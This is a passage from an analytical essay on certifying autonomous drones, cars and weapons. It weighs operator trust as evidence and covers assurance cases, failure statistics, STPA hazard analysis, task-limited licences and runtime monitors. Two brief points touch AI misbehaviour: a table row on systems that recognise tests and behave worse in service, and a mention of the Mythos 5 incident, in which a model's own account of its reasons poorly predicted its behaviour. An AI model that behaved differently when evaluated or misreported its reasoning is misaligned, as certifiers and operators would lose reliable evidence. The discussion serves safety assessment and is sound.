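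An authority can avoid much of this by measuring how often operators correctly predict the machine's behaviour and how often they reject its errors, rather than setting a pass mark for trust. Developers who persuaded operators to trust the machine more would then tend to get worse results, since operators who accept everything also accept the errors. An independent body would have to recruit the operators and keep the errors planted in the test secret. Developers could still drill operators on the kinds of error they expect in the test, but if those resemble the errors that occur in service, the drilled operators will also be better at catching errors in service.

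### Evidence about the machine, the team or acceptance

Trust evidence could support three kinds of claim, and the objections affect each one differently. The argument so far has not separated them. The first kind is about the machine, such as "the detector rarely misses a person". The second is about the human-machine team, such as "pilots take over in time when the drone hands them control". The third is about acceptance, such as "crews will leave the system switched on".

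| Objection | Claim about the machine | Claim about the team | Claim about acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators rarely see rare failures | Defeats a claim that such failures are rare | Limits the evidence to failures that testers can stage | Matters only if a failure later changes people's minds |
| Operators saw the same demonstrations as engineers | Defeats ratings as independent support | Little effect, since operators' reactions are new data | No effect |
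| Vendors gain from raising trust | Defeats ratings | Defeats ratings, but not independent tests of behaviour | Little effect, since people who have been persuaded do accept the system |
| A trust score becomes a target | Defeats the score | Defeats the score, but not a well-designed test of error detection | Weakens it if people answer to please the developer |
| The system recognises tests | Defeats reassurance, but not reports of misbehaviour | Weakens it, since operators practised with unusual behaviour | Weakens it if the system behaves worse in service |

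The case for using operators' general trust as evidence about a machine is now very weak. Their specific observations are still useful, mainly as leads for engineers. If a pilot reports that the drone drifts to the left, engineers can measure the drift and base the certification decision on the measurement rather than on her report.

Trust evidence supports claims about the team much better, because the authority also wants to know how operators behave. Only a test with pilots can settle the case of the two-second handover, for example. As Tate pointed out with his medical example, people, too, may act differently when they know someone is testing them. The test should therefore be designed carefully, since the authority has no other way to get the information.

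Attitudes are direct evidence for only one claim, that people accept a system. Acceptance can matter for safety, as it did when some F-16 units flew with their collision avoidance system switched off. An authority has to keep acceptance separate from safety, though, because people may accept a dangerous machine. Kusnirakova and Buhnova are concerned with acceptance when they describe certification as a way to build society's trust in self-driving cars. They found no earlier work that considered trust and ethics directly within certification, although Lyons and colleagues had proposed something close to it six years before. In Kusnirakova and Buhnova's account, however, trust is mainly a result of certification, so it could not also be grounds for the certificate.

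### Where Lyons and Tate disagree

Tate's 2021 paper does not cite the 2017 proposal, but it rejects some of the assumptions behind it. Both papers hold that traditional testing will not be enough for autonomous systems and that operators' reliance affects how well such systems perform. Tate is more demanding about claims concerning the team. Lyons and colleagues offer evidence about operators as a supplement, while Tate's definition of trustworthiness requires developers to show that the intended operators use the system correctly.

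Lyons and colleagues differ from Tate over transparency. They see it as a way for people to verify that a system is trustworthy, while Tate calls it "an incomplete notion of assurance". He thinks the metaphor is misleading because it suggests that everyone who looks through a clear enough window will see the same thing. In his view, an explanation is useful when it helps operators rely on a system appropriately or gives a particular audience more confidence in a particular claim. The table of roles in the 2017 article partly meets this objection, since it gives designers, testers and users different things to check. But Lyons and colleagues also hope to "balance the level of trust" between operator, certifier and designer, as if they had different amounts of one thing. Tate would say that the certifier needs assurance, that the operator needs to know when to rely on the machine, and that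 the two need not be balanced.

Lyons and colleagues also want design requirements intended to foster trust and its calibration, whereas Tate denies that designers can build trust into a system. His criticism applies less to the 2017 method than to the slogans he attacks, because graded training with real operators is a form of the trial and error he considers necessary.

Tate has the better case on whether evidence from operators could reduce other verification. He wants each claim about a system to have its own argument and evidence, so a claim about operators' behaviour normally adds to the work. A point in the 2017 article also supports his case: the human partner of a future autonomous system will not be able to take on the machine's workload if it fails. If so, an authority cannot count on operators to rescue the system from its worst failures, so the engineering evidence about those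 failures has to be strong enough on its own.

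## Putting operator evidence into an assurance case

Tate holds that every claim about a system needs its own argument and evidence. An assurance case is the document that records how those claims fit together. *T&E of Cognitive EW* (Tate, 2020) defines it as a structured argument that a system is dependable enough to field in a defined operational context. The international standard it cites, ISO/IEC 15026-2, requires a case to contain a main claim, the reasoning that connects it to smaller claims, the evidence for them and an explicit statement of assumptions.

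### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "this drone lands safely on any flat roof". Evidence is a record, such as a test log or a proof. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and every case needs one. As Tate puts it, "a pile of evidence is not an argument". A log of 5,000 safe landings supports the claim only if the test roofs resembled those the drone will land on in service.

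A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, or to doubt that the evidence supports it. An example is "All the test roofs were dry." The developer can answer it with tests on wet roofs, narrow the claim to dry roofs, or leave the doubt in the case for the authority to see. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, counted the parts of six published cases. The cases contained an average of 144 claims, 110 items of evidence and 99 defeaters. One case, for a ventilator, listed 81 defeaters and another 37 unresolved ones.

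Operators have long been part of assurance cases. Tate's list of traditional sources of evidence includes a trained human in the loop, alongside exhaustive testing and formal verification. The assumption that the operator will catch the machine's errors is usually unwritten. An assurance case states it as a claim that testers can check.

### A case for a supervised drone

A delivery drone flies itself over a town while an operator watches its camera picture and can take control. The authority will accept at most one accident per million flight hours. The developer divides this into two claims:

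1. The machine fails dangerously at most once in 10,000 flight hours.
2. The operator misses at most 1 percent of those failures.

If the claim about the machine and the claim about people are both true, the drone stays within the limit, as in the earlier example of an operator who catches 99 of every 100 errors. Engineering analysis and flight tests support the first claim, and trials with operators support the second.

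The division greatly reduces the testing needed. If something goes wrong with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials in a row without a problem is (1 − p)^n. Testers can rule out a value of p at 95 percent confidence once this chance drops below 5 percent. They would need about three million flight hours without an accident to show directly that the accident rate is below one per million hours, but only about 30,000 hours without a dangerous failure to show that the machine's failure rate is low enough.

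Suppose testers then stage one surprise failure for each of sixty operators, and all sixty catch it. Operators who miss 2 percent of failures would also produce this result about 30 percent of the time. Sixty successes show only that the miss rate is below about 5 percent. At that rate, the drone could have five accidents per million hours, five times the limit.

| Miss rate to rule out | Trials needed if nobody misses | Trials needed if one person misses | Accidents per million hours at that miss rate |
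|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 5 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 2 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 1 |

Even good operators could easily fail the strictest test. If they miss 0.5 percent of failures, half of what the claim allows, the chance that 299 operators in a row will succeed is only 22 percent.

Engineers can reduce the operator evidence needed by showing that the machine fails dangerously less often. If they can show that it does so only once in 50,000 hours, operators can miss 5 percent of those failures, and the sixty trials are enough. But the engineers then need about 150,000 flight hours without a dangerous failure, five times as many as before.

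### Why only the first surprise is clean evidence

After one staged failure, an operator knows that the drone can fail and that the testers are making it fail, so she watches it more closely. Reaching 300 trials by staging five failures for each of the sixty operators can therefore understate how often operators miss a first failure. Suppose they miss 4 percent of first surprises and catch everything afterwards. On average, the testers will record 2.4 misses in 300 trials, or 0.8 percent, and conclude that the claim probably holds.

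An operator who flies 500 hours a year will meet a dangerous failure about once in 20 years, so almost every failure in service will be the operator's first. The relevant miss rate is therefore the one for first failures, 4 percent, which is four times what the claim allows. The later trials are still useful for purposes such as finding out how quickly the extra alertness wears off, but testers should report them separately.

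The first surprise is also imperfect evidence, because the participant knows she is in a trial and has not had thousands of uneventful hours in which to relax. If testers reproduced those hours, with one failure per 10,000 hours, 299 first surprises would take 2.99 million flight hours, about as many as showing the accident rate directly. Operator trials therefore need fewer hours only because testers stage failures much more often than they would occur in service, and the assurance case has to assume that the higher failure rate does not make operators more alert.

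The research on complacency gives reason to doubt that assumption. It also affects how much safety the authority can expect to gain from a more reliable machine. Suppose engineers reduce dangerous failures from one in 10,000 hours to one in 100,000. If operators still miss 1 percent of them, accidents fall from 1 to 0.1 per million hours. If operators pay less attention and miss 5 percent, accidents fall only to 0.5, and if they miss 10 percent, accidents stay at 1.

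### When the same conditions defeat machine and operator

Multiplying the two rates is correct only if the second is the miss rate for failures that actually occur. Testers measure the miss rate for staged failures, which may happen in easier conditions.

The drone in this example uses the same camera to detect obstacles and to supply the operator's picture, and low sun dazzles that camera. Nine in ten dangerous failures happen in low sun, which accounts for one in ten flight hours.

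| | Normal light | Low sun | All flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flight hours | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Dangerous failures per million hours | 11 | 900 | 100 |
| Failures that operators miss | 0.2% | 8% | 7.2% |
| Accidents per million hours | 0.02 | 72 | 7.2 |

Testers who stage failures evenly across the flying day will put 10 percent of them in low sun. They will find an average miss rate of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 8 = 0.98 percent, multiply it by 100 failures per million hours, and report 0.98 accidents per million hours, just inside the limit. The true figure is 7.2. Both averages are accurate, but multiplying them wrongly assumes that failures are equally likely whether or not the operator can see them.

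Testers who know about the sun can correct this by staging nine failures in ten in low sun, or by calculating each condition separately. Engineers could also give the operator a second camera with a different view. Dependence can even help the operator if the machine tends to fail where people see well. But these corrections are possible only if someone has recognised the shared condition. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots that use AI, points out that apparently redundant components may share software, communications, calibration or power. It also says that human intervention gives little protection if the operator lacks the information, time or authority to act. For instance, a lost radio link could cut off both the drone's traffic data and the operator's controls at once.

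The case therefore needs a third claim, that the miss rate from the trials applies to the failures that will occur in service. If operators in service trust the drone much more than the trial participants did, or look at the screen less often, that difference is a defeater for the third claim. The authority cannot determine the real miss rate from this difference, but it has a reason to run the trials again.

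### Proving properties of a pilot and a software co-pilot

Some researchers analyse the human and the machine as one system from the start. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes a software co-pilot that the team built, with NASA sponsorship, for short passenger flights over cities. In one scenario, tall buildings disturb the GPS signal. The co-pilot compares GPS with two other position sensors, warns the pilot and recommends a replacement. It may switch sensors only if the pilot agrees.

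The researchers modelled the pilot as a component with "requirements", a word they kept in quotation marks because nobody can specify a person the way they would specify a part. One requirement is that she respond to every message about an unreliable sensor. A software tool then proved nine properties of the pair. One is that an unreliable sensor can be in use only if the pilot disagreed with the warning, the sensor has just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor was available a moment earlier.

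These proofs hold only if the co-pilot and the pilot both meet their requirements. The researchers translated the co-pilot's program into a second tool and checked it there, although the two models did not match perfectly. No tool could check the pilot this way, so her requirements would need tests in a simulator. The display could enforce a few of them, for example by greying out the command to abort a landing when the aircraft is not landing.

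The project uncovered nine errors, five of them in the co-pilot's design. For example, the co-pilot did not check that a sensor was reliable before recommending it. Another error was in the pilot's "requirements", where the model had her choose a landing site one step too late.

Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, examined what happens if the pilot doesn't respond. Two requirements on the pair then failed. One was that the pilot respond. The other was the property about unreliable sensors, for which the software produced a short counterexample in which the sensor in use is unreliable, a reliable one is available, the pilot says nothing, and the aircraft keeps using the unreliable one.

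The extended design lets the co-pilot switch sensors by itself if the pilot does not respond within five seconds, subject to a safety threshold. This changes what the operator trials must show. In the original design, a silent pilot leaves the aircraft on a bad sensor, so the assurance case needs evidence that pilots are rarely silent. With automatic switching, safety depends less on the pilot responding and more on the co-pilot correctly identifying the faulty sensor. Davis reports in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* that the NASA project also analysed late responses. This work does not estimate how often real pilots are late or silent, but it identifies which lapses would matter, so testers know what to measure.

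### Who is flying? Hazards in the handover

A proof can cover only the requirements that somebody has thought of. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method for finding the missing ones. As the Department of Defense guidebook describes it, analysts list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. For each control action, they ask when it would be dangerous to take it, omit it, take it at the wrong time, continue it too long, or stop it too soon. Then they work out how each dangerous case could arise.

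*STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) illustrates the method with a drone that lands on an aircraft carrier. The drone is low on fuel, but it aborts its landing because it infers a strong crosswind from the way it slips sideways at altitude. The operator has a report that the wind at the landing site is acceptable, so she expects the drone to land and doesn't force it to. If she asks it to try again, it will abort again. Nothing has broken, and she has acted sensibly on what she knows. The designers had left out a crosswind measurement because they considered it redundant.

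Testing this drone's reliability or the operator's alertness might not reveal the problem. It arises because the drone and the operator have different information about the wind, and neither has access to the other's assumptions.

Bowers and Thomas applied STPA to the XQ-58A, an uncrewed US military aircraft, before neural networks first flew it in July 2023. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. In three sessions totalling 11 days, including training, the team treated the neural network as a black box that could do anything at any time, and asked whether the safeguards and people around it could cope. The Department of Defense reports that they found 50 further safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the flight test procedures.

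Some of these issues concerned who was in control. The remote pilot had no direct indication of what the neural network was doing. He could see whether "autonomy mode" was on, but this did not always mean that the network was flying the aircraft. The abstract of the original paper, in MIT AeroAstro's *"Safety implications of autonomous vehicles" wins Best Paper* (2023), calls the scenarios that could follow from this confusion potentially catastrophic. A scripted manoeuvre meant to return control safely to the human introduced risks of its own. Another safeguard limited each of the network's commands separately but let through dangerous combinations.

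In the delivery drone's assurance case, an ambiguous handover would be a defeater for the claim that operators catch 99 percent of failures. An operator may notice a failure at once and still not act, because she thinks that she already has control or that the machine does. Sixty trials in which the display always showed the right mode would not expose this problem.

Finding 50 issues does not show that STPA is better than other methods, because no second team spent 11 days analyzing the same aircraft with a different method. Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook, and the Department of Defense warns that the quality of results can vary widely with the analysts' expertise. The aircraft's design was already fixed, so the team mostly had to change procedures. Each new procedure gives people more to remember, and Bowers and Thomas call this kind of remedy heavy-handed and recommend using STPA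 during design.

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes an FAA-sponsored evaluation in which experts from several aviation authorities and NASA applied STPA to real systems that had already gone through standard assessment. They found flaws in design, requirements and human interaction that independent teams using existing methods had overlooked. Most also believed that STPA would catch the Boeing 737 MAX's automation and human factors problems more reliably than current practice. That opinion is weaker evidence because the 737 MAX accidents were already well known.

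The same experts noted that companies are reluctant to bring more effective methods to regulators because new concerns could delay certification. A developer who writes an assurance case has a similar reason to leave out defeaters, so the authority should have someone else look for them.

STPA does not produce probabilities, so a developer cannot include 50 issues found with it when multiplying the failure rate by the miss rate. The developer has to remove each hazard or leave it in the case as a defeater, and the authority then has to judge how much the remaining defeaters matter.

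### The dispute over numbers for confidence

Some researchers want to express that judgement as a number that measures how strongly someone should believe the accident rate is below the limit.

Suppose an assessor of the drone's case is 95 percent confident in the claim about the machine and 95 percent confident in the claim about operators. If she treats the two as independent, her confidence that both are true is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent. If she then includes the third claim, that the trial results apply in service, and gives it 60 percent, the total drops to about 54 percent. No experiment produced the 60 percent, yet it affects the total more than all the flight tests do. An assessor who forgot the third claim would report 90 percent, so this method can give a less careful case a higher score.

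More elaborate methods try to deal with this. Diemert and Weber compare three:

- Hobbs and Lloyd use a Bayesian belief network, which calculates the probability of each claim from the claims and evidence beneath it. A "leakage" value represents doubt that those do not account for, which is where a forgotten claim would belong.
- Idmessaoud and colleagues use Dempster-Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability. The assessor rates how acceptable each item of evidence is and, separately, how sure she is of that rating.
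- Diemert and Weber's own method, Certus, lets assessors use nine verbal levels, from "reject" to "certain", and write rules for combining them.

Critics doubt that such methods scale to cases of realistic size. Diemert and Weber quote an earlier review by Graydon and Holloway, who found "no empirical evidence of scalability" in the papers they examined. In a recent survey, practitioners named the extra effort as a key barrier. Diemert and Weber therefore estimated the effort for a case with about 350 claims and items of evidence. Their average estimates were 13 hours for Certus, 14 for the Bayesian method and 26 for the Dempster-Shafer method. If assessors had to make every possible decision by hand, Certus would require more than 10,000, compared with 971 for the Bayesian method.

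These hours are estimates from a model, not measurements of people at work. About 11 of the 13 hours for Certus depend on the assumption that an assessor needs five minutes for each item of evidence. At half an hour per item, the total would be about 68 hours. That would still be far less than 30,000 hours of test flights, so effort alone is a weak objection to using these methods on a high-risk system.

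Accuracy is the harder problem, and an estimate of working time cannot settle it. The average figure for the Bayesian method also assumes that software fills in the leakage value by default in four steps out of five. Assessors would then seldom think about the doubt that their case leaves out, although that doubt mattered most for the drone. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends assurance cases but lists calculating overall confidence among their difficulties. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still lists combining different kinds of evidence among the open research problems.

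Even an inaccurate confidence score can be useful if people treat a low score as a signal to review the claim. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose giving claims a score that changes as evidence arrives during operation. If the score falls below a threshold, such as 0.95, the claim reopens for review. So far they have implemented only the design stage, with software that rewrites parts of the case whenever the results of formal verification change. Their example is a robot that inspects a nuclear store. To prevent unsafe overrides, the robot ignores its operator's commands when radiation is high, so its assurance case cannot rely on the operator as a safeguard in those conditions.

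The delivery drone's case does rely on its operator, and the figures that come from testers' counts deserve the most weight in it. All sixty operators caught their first surprise, so the miss rate for first surprises in those conditions is probably below 5 percent. An authority can check that from the records, but it can't check the assessor's 60 percent in the same way, and it would learn more from reading the defeaters behind such a low figure.

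## Licences limited by task, and evidence from service

An authority can approve a system for only the conditions where it has good evidence. Tate and colleagues propose doing this through evidence-based licensure, in which a licence would permit stated missions, in stated surroundings, under a stated way of operating, and the authority would widen it as evidence grew. The evidence could include proofs, test results, the developer's track record and the system's own history in similar conditions. The licence would often cover a human-machine team, so an authority might license a drone under close human control well before it licensed the same drone to fly by itself.

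### A drone that earns wider permission

One example is a reconnaissance drone that plans its own route to a target. Strong wind pushes it off its path and makes its estimates of its own speed less accurate, so it has trouble avoiding trees, buildings and utility poles. The authority would first license it for light wind over flat terrain. It would then issue separate licences for stronger wind and for terrain with obstacles, neither of which would allow both at once, and finally a licence for general use.

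The combination of strong wind and obstacles needs its own evidence. Suppose the drone strays up to 1 metre from its path in light wind and up to 6 metres in strong wind, and plans to pass obstacles at a distance of 4 metres. It can pass every test in strong wind over flat ground without obstacles, and every test among poles in light wind. It could still hit a pole in strong wind, because it can stray more than 4 metres.

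A restricted licence also limits what the authority learns from service. A year of flights in light wind gives little evidence of how the drone handles strong wind, so somebody has to fly it outside its licence, in controlled tests, before the authority can widen the licence. Under the proposal, testers and users would therefore share their data throughout the drone's service.

### An independent standard of good behaviour

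Testers need a way to judge a flight whose route nobody scripted. Tate and colleagues suggest a "normative oracle", a standard of good behaviour that testers derive from users' needs rather than the drone's design. They compare its three parts to an answer key, a grader and a score. An oracle can judge a route without planning one, because recognising that a vehicle has got stuck is easy even when choosing a good path through rough terrain is hard.

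For the reconnaissance drone, an oracle might require at least 3 metres of clearance from every obstacle. A flight that reached its target but passed half a metre from a pole would score badly, which would warn testers before any collision. Oracles can also score human operators. If an oracle establishes when an operator should have taken control, testers can tell her useful overrides from her needless ones. But an oracle's scores are only as reliable as the requirements it is based on. If nobody thought to include overhead cables, the drone could get a perfect score even if it flew just below one.

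### Monitoring in flight and recertification

Developers can build some of these checks into the system. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends runtime assurance, in which a small, predictable program monitors the autonomous software and can force it into a safe state. An authority may be able to verify this program even if it cannot verify the autonomous software. However, the guidebook warns that defining the boundary of safe behaviour and checking it in real time are both difficult.

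The monitor also needs testing. Tate and colleagues describe a fault in the Boeing 787. Developers had turned a check for misaligned packets of transponder data into part of a routine that corrected them. The developers set no standard for the new routine and did not monitor it during tests, so they did not know how often packets were misaligned or how long the aircraft took to recover. In the companion volume, Tate and colleagues add that developers must verify both the monitor and the logic that switches control to it.

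A monitor could also check whether a system is still within the limits of its approval. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) proposes giving a system one model of its own components and another of its certified limits. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10 times, the system can recognise a malfunction and ask for help. A sensor that reports on time but gives wrong values is harder to detect. For example, strong wind degrades the speed estimates that the reconnaissance drone might use to calculate wind strength. The drone could leave its licensed conditions without detecting it, so it would need an independent wind report.

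Tate and colleagues suggest recertifying systems that learn, which could happen periodically or after particular events. If monitoring showed a growing gap between a drone's decisions and the oracle's standard, the authority could recall the drone. A retest might widen or narrow its licence, and if the licence narrowed, engineers might be able to restore the drone's original software.

### What a driving test leaves out

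A driver's licence is also limited, in that it does not cover buses or motorcycles. The authority issues it on evidence such as age, training, a road test and past record. The test is short, and a new driver may later meet hazards it did not cover, such as a fallen power line or a flooded road.

Driving examiners can leave some abilities untested because they know a good deal about people in general. Sivak and Schoettle (2015), in *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, note that no US jurisdiction tests drivers' ability to recognise visual patterns, presumably because all people have it. Computer vision has improved greatly since then, but an authority still cannot assume that a machine has every ability that usually accompanies good driving in a person. Similarly, the law treats age as a rough sign of judgement, which is why a twelve-year-old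 who drives superbly cannot get a licence. An authority has no equivalent sign for software.

Military pilots also get much of their authority from assumptions about their judgement. According to *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a University of Maryland dissertation, naval officials use engineering methods to clear an aircraft for flight by a qualified pilot, but qualifying the pilot is "largely a trust process". A commanding officer trusts the pilot to make good decisions in abnormal conditions. The dissertation analyses flight tests in which an autonomous system completed a pilot's task under controlled conditions but failed in unanticipated conditions, where a pilot would have used judgement.

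Driving tests can still expose faults in machines. An opinion piece in The Hill describes a licensing test of roughly 50 parts, developed by the vehicle testing centre Mcity, that revealed several deficiencies in commercial self-driving systems. Failing such a test is clear evidence against a machine, but passing is weaker evidence than it would be for a person, because it supports fewer conclusions about situations outside the test.

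In *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, Tate (2019) suggests closing this gap by measuring how the machine reaches its decisions. If a vehicle hits a tree, testers should be able to tell whether it failed to detect the tree, failed to recognise it, lacked the information that trees are impassable, planned its path badly, or chose the tree over something worse. A machine that consistently acts for the right reasons should also do well in untested situations. This would replace the examiner's assumption about people with evidence about the machine. This approach works best for systems built from separate modules that testers can inspect. With a large neural network, testers may have little beyond the model's own account of its reasons, and the replays of the Mythos 5 incident showed that such an account can predict behaviour poorly.

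The comparison also fails because experience helps people and machines differently. Many places give young drivers a restricted licence so that they can practise in easy conditions before facing hard ones. Sivak and Schoettle point out that driving by day does not prepare a machine to drive at night if night driving needs different sensors or software. They still accept restricted licences for machines, because a manufacturer may know its vehicle cannot yet handle snow. The drone's licences work the same way, and widen because engineers improve the drone or testers learn more about it, not because the drone has practised.

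### Approval by task and trust by task

The Department of Defense guidebook of September 2025 recommends a related method, task-based certification. Testers break a mission into tasks, build realistic scenarios for each and measure accuracy, time and safety. The authority then approves the system only for the tasks it performs well enough. The guidebook compares this with how human operators gain qualifications one at a time as they train. It acknowledges that scenarios are expensive to build and that scoring complex decisions can be subjective.

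According to the guidebook, assessing people and machines together on each task helps to "calibrate trust more appropriately to specific tasks". This is plausible, because an operator who knows that her drone is approved to navigate but not to land has a reason to trust the two functions differently, which Lee and See call functional specificity. But the guidebook cites no experiment that tests the claim, and the Patriot is a discouraging precedent, because the US Army distinguished between missiles and aircraft but its crews' trust did not reflect that distinction.

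Approval also doesn't establish whether the drone is better than its operator, which she needs to know, because the authority compares the drone with a required standard. A landing detector might meet the standard in fog and still be less accurate there than an experienced pilot. Researchers could test the guidebook's claim by giving one group of operators a list of approved tasks and another group a general certificate. They could then compare how often each group catches errors on approved and unapproved tasks.

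The word "licence" may affect trust. *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues, 2026) suggests that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust better than technical checklists. If so, people might also assume that a licensed machine has the common sense of a licensed driver, an assumption the test cannot support.

### Three million hours without a failure

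A machine can have a much longer track record than a human applicant. Someone who drives an hour a day for 60 years drives about 22,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 identical drones, each flying 2,000 hours a year, flies that many in about four days.

Even so, rare failures take a long time to rule out. If failures occur independently at a constant rate r per hour, ruling out that rate at 95 percent confidence, as in the delivery drone's assurance case, takes t failure-free hours, where

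t = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r.

The three million hours needed for a limit of one failure per million hours would take the whole fleet 18 months. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. The drone must also be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of completing the period without a failure. If it fails on average once in three million hours, three times better than required, that chance is only 37 percent.

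*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that this 95 percent describes how reliably the test would expose an unsafe system. It is not the probability that the drone is safe enough, which also depends on what assessors knew about the drone beforehand.

The hours must come from comparable conditions. If the fleet flies 2.7 million hours in light wind and 300,000 in strong wind, the strong-wind record rules out only rates above about one failure per 100,000 hours, ten times the limit. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, notes more generally that two people running identical software can face different failure rates because they use it differently. Zhao also warns that dependent observations carry less information than independent ones. For example, a thousand drones flying through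 the same calm week with the same map provide less evidence about that map than a thousand independent tests would.

Engineering evidence can reduce the driving needed to show that a self-driving car is safe. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, by the standard method, a car needs 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it is as safe as US human drivers were in 2013. They also use a more flexible method, in which assessors state a few beliefs in advance and the required mileage is calculated under the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with those beliefs. Assessors who start out 90 percent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human need 69 million miles, while those who start out only 10 percent confident need 476 million. The lower figure is justified only if the engineering evidence supports 90 percent confidence.

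### What an update does to the record

A track record applies only to the version that produced it. If the drone fleet receives new software every month, each version flies only about 167,000 hours, enough to rule out rates above roughly 18 failures per million hours. Adding the hours from different months together assumes that no update made the drone worse.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how much difference that assumption makes. In their example, a car has driven the required 69 million miles without a fatality before its developer updates it.

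| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

At 80 percent confidence, the new version needs more driving than the old one did. This is because the pessimistic calculation allows for the case where the old version was almost perfect and the new one is barely acceptable, which no number of miles driven by the old version can rule out. The same calculation applies when a developer moves an unchanged car to a new city.

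Tate wrote in 2021 that operators' trust changes as they watch a system and become familiar with it, so after a software update it still reflects the old version for a while. Suppose a drone used to drift in gusts, and operators learned to take over when the wind rose. An update fixes the drift but makes the drone turn too late near poles. The operators keep taking over in gusts unnecessarily and relax near poles, where they now need to step in. If the licence depends partly on their ability to catch errors, the authority should repeat the operator trials for every task the update affects, even if the display looks the same.

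### Overrides, near misses and disengagements

Accidents are too rare to guide most licensing decisions, so an authority may turn to more frequent events, such as disengagements, in which control of a self-driving vehicle passes to its human driver. Zhao and colleagues consider forecasts of disengagement rates useful for planning but argue against basing safety claims on them.

Disengagement counts are hard to interpret because they depend on the driver's trust as well as on the vehicle. Suppose a vehicle makes 100 dangerous manoeuvres a year. Its drivers take over in time to stop 95 of them in the first year, but only 70 in the second, because they trust the vehicle more. Disengagements have fallen by 26 percent, which looks like progress, but the dangerous manoeuvres that nobody stopped have risen from 5 to 30.

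Engineers can judge overrides by replaying each one in simulation. They should also check a random sample of flights without overrides, since errors that operators missed will appear only in those flights. The oracle can then classify each override as justified or needless, and identify missed errors in the sampled flights.

Near misses provide evidence sooner than accidents. If one near miss in a hundred ends in an accident, a limit of one accident per million hours corresponds to 100 near misses per million hours, and 30,000 hours without a near miss would be enough to show that the drone meets the limit. But the ratio has to hold for the drone's current version and operating conditions. If an update made one near miss in ten end in an accident, the same record would be compatible with ten accidents per million hours. Sensors should record the near misses, because operators who trust the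 drone may not notice that it came close to anything.

The Department of Defense guidebook suggests plotting failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions over time to predict when a system will be good enough. It cautions that most of the models used for this do not account for changes in the environment. Widening a licence is a deliberate change of environment, so a curve fitted to flights in light wind may predict poorly as soon as the drone is allowed to fly in strong wind.

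A count of repaired faults is an even less reliable sign of progress. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent one failure in 50 years, whereas removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten in the same period. An authority reviewing operators' reports should therefore ask how often each problem occurs in service and how much harm it could do, as well as how many problems the developer has fixed.

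## Operator evidence in current approval rules

Approval rules for weapons, airliners, cars and medical devices already call for some evidence about operators, from a training certificate to a record of the mistakes people make while testers watch. An authority learns far more from observed mistakes than from a certificate, but not every rule requires testing for them, and a poor result does not always keep a system out of use.

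### Autonomous weapons

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive does not cover unarmed drones. It requires a weapon's design to let the people in charge of it exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, but its glossary does not define this phrase.

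Before formal development, senior officials review a weapon's design and the plans for testing it. Before fielding, they also need evidence about its operators. They must verify that the weapon's capabilities, interface, tactics and training have been shown to allow this human judgment. They also check that trained operators can readily understand the interface, that it shows the system's status, and that operators have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Weak evidence about operators can therefore block a weapon, because if the officials refuse approval, the directive's flow chart ends with the instruction "Do not develop or field the system."

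The directive requires a demonstration but doesn't specify how many operators must take part, whether they must face a failure, or how often they must respond correctly. Suppose twelve operators each halt an engagement when a tester tells them to. This demonstrates that the controls work and that people can use them, but the Patriot crews of 2003 could also halt their engagements. The test shows very little about whether the operators would notice for themselves that the weapon had picked the wrong target.

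The directive requires the military services to certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities and in how to use it with appropriate judgment. The certificate records what instructors taught, and the Patriot crews' instructors had taught them not to question the system. The services must also periodically review their training to ensure that operators understand the system's limitations under realistic conditions, which offers some protection against similar teaching. The directive does not require a test of whether the training changed what operators do.

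Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. The largest exemption covers weapons that work under an operator's supervision, attack equipment rather than people, and defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks. A Patriot battery firing at missiles would probably qualify. Exempt weapons still need rigorous testing, a clear interface and trained operators, but the three officials don't check the evidence. The exemption makes sense if supervision is a strong safeguard, but a supervisor has very little time to question each target during a sudden or massed attack. Supervision of these weapons therefore needs the most careful testing.

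The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for urgent military need. According to AGORA, a public database of AI laws, Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver to the congressional defence committees within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration. The report doesn't replace the evidence about operators that the review would have examined.

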